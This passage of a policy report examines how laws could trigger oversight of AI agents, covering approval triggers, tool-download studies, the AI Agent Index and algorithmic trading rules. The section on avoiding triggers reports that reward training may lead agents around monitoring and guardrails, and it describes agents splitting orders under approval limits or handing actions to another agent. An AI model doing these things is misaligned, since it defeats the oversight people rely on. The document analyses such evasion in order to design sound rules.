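| Every write | 38 sandbox writes, 10 repository writes, 2 live changes | 50 | 25 minutes |
| Every lasting external change | 10 repository writes, 2 live changes | 12 | 6 minutes |
| Irreversible changes, if the company classes only the live changes that way | 2 live changes | 2 | 1 minute |

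Requiring approval for **every tool call** would in principle miss nothing, but asking the programmer 200 times could give less protection than asking only about the two calls that affect customers. The programmer would see up to 198 other prompts before those two, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands once they had seen many prompts.

Requiring approval for **every write** removes three quarters of the prompts but misses any read that discloses information, for example through a web address that contains a customer's details. Of the 50 approvals that remain, 38 are for sandbox files that the theatre will delete.

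If the trigger is **every lasting external change**, the programmer no longer sees the sandbox writes. That is reasonable if the sandbox is sealed, but if it has an internet connection, a program the agent writes there could send data out when it runs. This trigger also misses the same leaks through reading. A faulty repair that begins in the sandbox is checked only when the agent copies it into the repository.

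**Irreversible changes.** This trigger excludes the 10 repository writes because the team can restore an earlier version. But colleagues may build on a faulty change before anyone notices it, or the company's software may automatically release it to customers. It is also unclear whether the live changes count as reversible. If the agent sets a ticket price to $5 instead of $50, the theatre can correct it in seconds but may already have sold 300 seats. If the company counts the price change as reversible because it keeps good backups, this trigger could require no approvals.

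The theatre doesn't have to use the same trigger for every oversight step.

| Step | Sensible trigger | Number in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Every tool call | 200 |
| Means of undoing | Every lasting external change | 12 |
| Approval | Each live change, plus one review of the repository writes together | 3 |
| Incident report | Harm, whichever type of call caused it | 0 if nothing goes wrong |

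Logging can cover everything because it doesn't take up anyone's attention at the time, but the logs may contain private data and need protection. Reviewing the 10 repository writes as one set of changes lets the programmer see how they fit together. With only three decisions to make, the programmer could spend more than 30 seconds on each. Incident reports have to depend on what happened. If one of the 150 reads exposed customers' card details, the theatre should report it, even though no approval rule based on writes would have covered that call.

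Companies may not keep full logs unless the law requires it. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring creates evidence that a regulator can later use against the company, while a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. The S. 5051 draft would remove some of that choice by requiring real-time records. The user could see the records on request but could also direct the agent to delete them, which might destroy the best evidence of a mistake that affected someone else.

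Incident reports are also less informative for agents than for ordinary software. Reed and colleagues note that a model's precise response can't be reproduced, so one failure is weak evidence of whether the same agent will fail that way again. A report with the full sequence of calls would at least show what the agent had read before it acted and which permissions it used.

### Can anyone observe effects at scale?

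A regulator might also want to know how many agents can make lasting changes, and in which industries. Stein tried to track this over time using a collection of published tools for the Model Context Protocol, which also shows how many tools only read data. He started with 73,338 possible tool packages from public websites and removed those that weren't genuine or didn't clearly describe their tools, which left 19,388.

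An AI model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, using categories from a NIST taxonomy. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools. A smaller group checked whether packages gave access to a narrow environment, such as one company's database, or an open one, such as the web. They agreed with the model 72% of the time, less often than the first group did. This suggests that a tool's type of effect is easier to judge than its reach.

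| | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of all downloads | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools' share of downloads from registered companies' packages | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools' share of all downloads | 41% | 50% |

The rise in action tools is large enough to suggest a real change in what developers want agents to do, but downloads don't measure how often agents act. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the packages. He counted each installation of a package as one use of every tool in it, although a developer may install a package of ten tools and use only one. The figures also leave out companies' private tools and many of the tools built into chatbots.

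The "action" category is also broader than NIST's external-state wording because it includes code that runs in a sandbox. In the run of 200 calls, it would probably include all 50 writes, only 12 of which made lasting external changes. Stein suggests that future studies could also record how long an action's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them.

General-purpose tools are a more serious problem for this kind of monitoring. A tool called "transfer cryptocurrency" has an obvious effect, but an agent can use a browser tool to read the news, buy a car or download malware. Among general-purpose packages, those with action tools accounted for 94% of downloads. As these tools spread, it becomes harder to predict what an agent will do from a list of its tools. Stein adds that his method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them. By February 2026, 62% of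 new packages showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped write them.

Tool monitoring works better for a narrow type of action. In a study that was part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, Stein found 47 packages that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. He sensibly suggests using such figures to decide which companies to interview or ask for usage data. The figures can show that agents' access to payments is growing, but not which company needs to register or which payment needs approval.

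#### What the AI Agent Index counts

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* examined a small number of products in depth. Its researchers combined elements of several existing definitions and turned some of them into concrete requirements. A product had to meet all of these:

- **Autonomy:** the user and the agent at least plan and carry out tasks together
- **Goal complexity:** the agent can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and work from a high-level request
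- **Interaction with its environment:** the agent can write to a computer and choose its tools
- **Generality:** the agent can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks

The researchers also required some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. They excluded products that weren't publicly available or that needed programming skill to set up. They kept 30 of the 95 candidates.

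Some of these requirements would work in law, such as permission to write, which anyone with access to the product can check. Others suit only a survey. The web research assistant would fail the requirements because it can't write, and the shopping agent would probably fail because it does only one kind of task. The coding agent would qualify only if it could do general work by writing code, which is why the Index includes Claude Code but leaves out narrower coding tools. A law on unauthorised spending that used the same requirements could miss the shopping agent, the only test system designed to spend money.

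The Index also shows that a regulator could establish little from public information, which was unavailable for 135 of the 240 entries about safety. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries on their products, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. A trigger that depends on an agent's tools, settings or test results would need a rule requiring companies to disclose them.

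### Algorithmic trading as a precedent

The European Union already attaches duties to one type of automated action without defining the kind of machine that performs it. MiFID II, its 2014 directive on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention", such as whether to place an order, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to a trading venue or confirms completed trades.

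The definition requires both an effect, an order on a financial market, and software that determined something about that order. It applies regardless of how intelligent the software is or whether it has goals. It would cover a simple program that sells shares at a fixed price as well as an AI agent that chose the shares itself.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, explains how supervisors should apply the definition. ESMA (2026) calls the briefing non-binding in its announcement, but the briefing deals with several problems that a law on agents would also face.

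| Situation | ESMA's answer |
|---|---|
| Software sets the price and a trader authorises the order | Algorithmic trading |
| Software only tells a trader about an opportunity, and execution isn't automated | Not algorithmic trading |
| Software automatically breaks a large order into smaller ones | Algorithmic trading |
| A firm uses another company's algorithm | The firm remains fully responsible |
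| One firm's algorithm creates an order and another firm executes it | The executing firm is responsible, and both are if both engage in algorithmic trading |

The first row covers approval prompts. ESMA says a trader's authorisation does not count as human intervention that takes a firm outside the definition, because the software has still determined the price. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, which reproduces the British version of a supporting EU rule, helps explain why. Under that rule, a system has limited or no human intervention if it makes decisions at any of several stages, from initiating an order to executing it.

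The same supporting rule may fit AI agents less well, because it refers to decisions made "according to pre-determined parameters". A firm could argue that an agent built on a language model works out its own parameters as it runs. It would be odd for the rule to cover predictable systems but not unpredictable ones. ESMA's description of an algorithm as instructions or rules that autonomously determine part of an order also weakens the firm's argument. Still, a drafter who copied the definition should omit the phrase about pre-determined parameters.

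The action-based trigger also creates duties before release. A trading firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change, which ESMA says could include retraining a machine-learning component or using the algorithm in a new market. A payments law could similarly cover any system that determines the recipient, amount or timing of a payment, and require tests before release and approval for large transfers.

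Algorithmic trading is easier to regulate than agents in general. Orders have a standard form and pass through known venues, and the firms that place them usually need a licence. No similar records cover everything a coding agent might alter. The definition of algorithmic trading has also become a very broad trigger in practice, since professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to ESMA. This breadth is tolerable because ESMA accepts that simpler trading needs less extensive testing. A law on agents would need the same flexibility if most office software began to act by itself.

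### How people could avoid a trigger

Companies have an incentive to arrange their systems to avoid costly duties. Agents can also avoid a trigger without anyone intending it. Reed and colleagues warn that training by reward may lead agents to find ways around monitoring and guardrails that obstruct their goals.

#### Splitting and merging actions

Suppose a company requires approval for purchases above $500. An agent that needs 12 office chairs at $90 each could place 12 separate orders and spend $1,080 without approval. The company can prevent this by applying the limit to total payments for the same task or to the same supplier. It also has to choose the period that the total covers, because an agent could spread the orders over several weeks.

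ESMA warns about a similar problem with trading software, where a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms can also claim to have thousands of separate strategies, or treat many different ones as a single strategy, and both make testing and supervision less effective. ESMA therefore defines a strategy by its trading objective and observable behaviour, not by how the firm divides up its code.

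Developers can evade a trigger that counts tool calls by merging several actions into one call. The Index required the ability to make three calls, which is reasonable for a survey that companies have little reason to evade. If a statute used the same number, a developer could combine searching, comparing and ordering in one tool, so the shopping agent could buy something with one call. An effect test is harder to avoid this way because the order still reaches the shop.

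#### Using a person or another agent

A company could also put a person between the agent and the action. ESMA's reasoning already covers cases where the person merely signs off. A harder case is a company that removes its agent's payment tool and has a clerk enter whatever supplier and amount the agent recommends. An effect test limited to tool calls would miss this payment because the clerk makes it. A law could still cover the arrangement if it applied based on who determined the amount, as MiFID II does for orders. But such a law might also cover a budgeting app whose user followed its advice exactly, so it would need to be limited to businesses or to large payments.

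In the theatre example, the coding agent could message a separate release agent to make the two live changes, which would reduce the coding agent's own count of live changes to zero. A better rule would treat the message as the action it triggers, unless a person makes a real decision in between. Someone would then have to match the two agents' logs, which is difficult if the agents belong to different companies.

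The S. 5051 draft partly addresses this problem. If a user allows an agent to pass on its authority, the recipient takes on the same duties as the original agent. ESMA's approach to outsourcing is stricter in one respect, because a firm that uses somebody else's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The same requirement would be useful for any company whose agent relies on another company's agent.

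#### Mislabelling tools and environments

Developers can also mislabel a tool, for instance by marking one that edits records as read-only. Labels for environments can be inaccurate too. If the theatre called its shared repository a sandbox, the count of lasting external changes in the run would fall from 12 to two, even though colleagues would still depend on the files.

An inspector can check the labels against the tools' permissions, but the organisation an agent acts on may have better evidence. A shop, for example, knows whether it received an order, whatever the agent's developer called the tool. Under the S. 5051 draft, a platform could refuse access to agents from unregistered providers and to any agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud. It would have to report suspected violations of its security standards to the FTC.

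Platforms also have commercial reasons to find fault with a competitor's agent. The draft therefore requires a platform that refuses access on security grounds to explain why and allow time to fix the problem. The agent's provider could also appeal to the FTC.

### The case for not defining agents

The problems with each trigger suggest that legislators might do better to regulate actions and uses and leave "AI agent" undefined. *AI Agents Under EU Law* makes the most detailed case for this approach. It argues that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it operates in, the external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. Most agents have similar architectures, so classifying them by architecture does little to distinguish their risks.

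Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an agent that summarises meeting notes has mainly transparency duties, while the provider of a high-risk recruitment agent has many more, even if both agents run on the same model and scaffold. If a coding agent's work goes into a connected product, the EU's law on product cybersecurity may apply too. The provider's first task is therefore to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

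Such a list can reveal permissions that an agent doesn't need. An assistant that sorts and summarises email needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. A provider can remove those permissions without deciding whether the assistant is an agent.

Regulators have already applied general rules to AI systems without needing a definition of an AI agent. Reed and colleagues describe how the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 because it included personal data in its answers without a legal basis. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the UK also took action against Clearview AI, whose software had automatically collected more than three billion images of faces. They held the company responsible for what its software did.

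The British government adopted this principle for AI in general, writing in a 2022 policy paper that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (quoted by Ritchie and colleagues). Existing regulators would apply their own rules in fields such as finance and broadcasting. This would let each regulator concentrate on harms it understands, and would avoid a definition that might soon become outdated.

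But the approach is hard to apply to general-purpose products. A company that sells a platform for building agents may not know whether its customers will use it to write newsletters or screen job applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says the company may have to exclude risky uses or design for the most demanding use it can foresee. The first option makes the product less useful, and the second burdens customers who only want a newsletter.

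Providers may also be unable to list every external action that some agents can take. A customer service agent with five tools has a short list, but a coding agent with a command line can write a program to do almost anything its permissions allow. Its provider can list only the permissions and connected systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also warns that an agent's behaviour can drift as it runs, and concludes that high-risk systems with untraceable drift can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements.

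Rules about use can also leave gaps in responsibility. Ritchie and colleagues explain that under British law, a person's liability often depends on what they knew, expected or intended. Someone who starts an agent may not know that it will commit fraud. Parliament could amend the laws on fraud, computer misuse and dozens of other subjects separately, but Ritchie and colleagues prefer general principles for criminal liability involving agents. Those principles would need to specify which systems they cover.

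Some laws must also define the system because they give it a particular status. S. 5051 would require large platforms to admit certain agents, so a platform must be able to tell which software qualifies. A rule requiring human approval for every payment above a certain amount doesn't need such a definition, and can apply to an AI agent, a simple script or a thermostat that orders its own heating oil. But the rule must still define what counts as one payment and who counts as having approved it.
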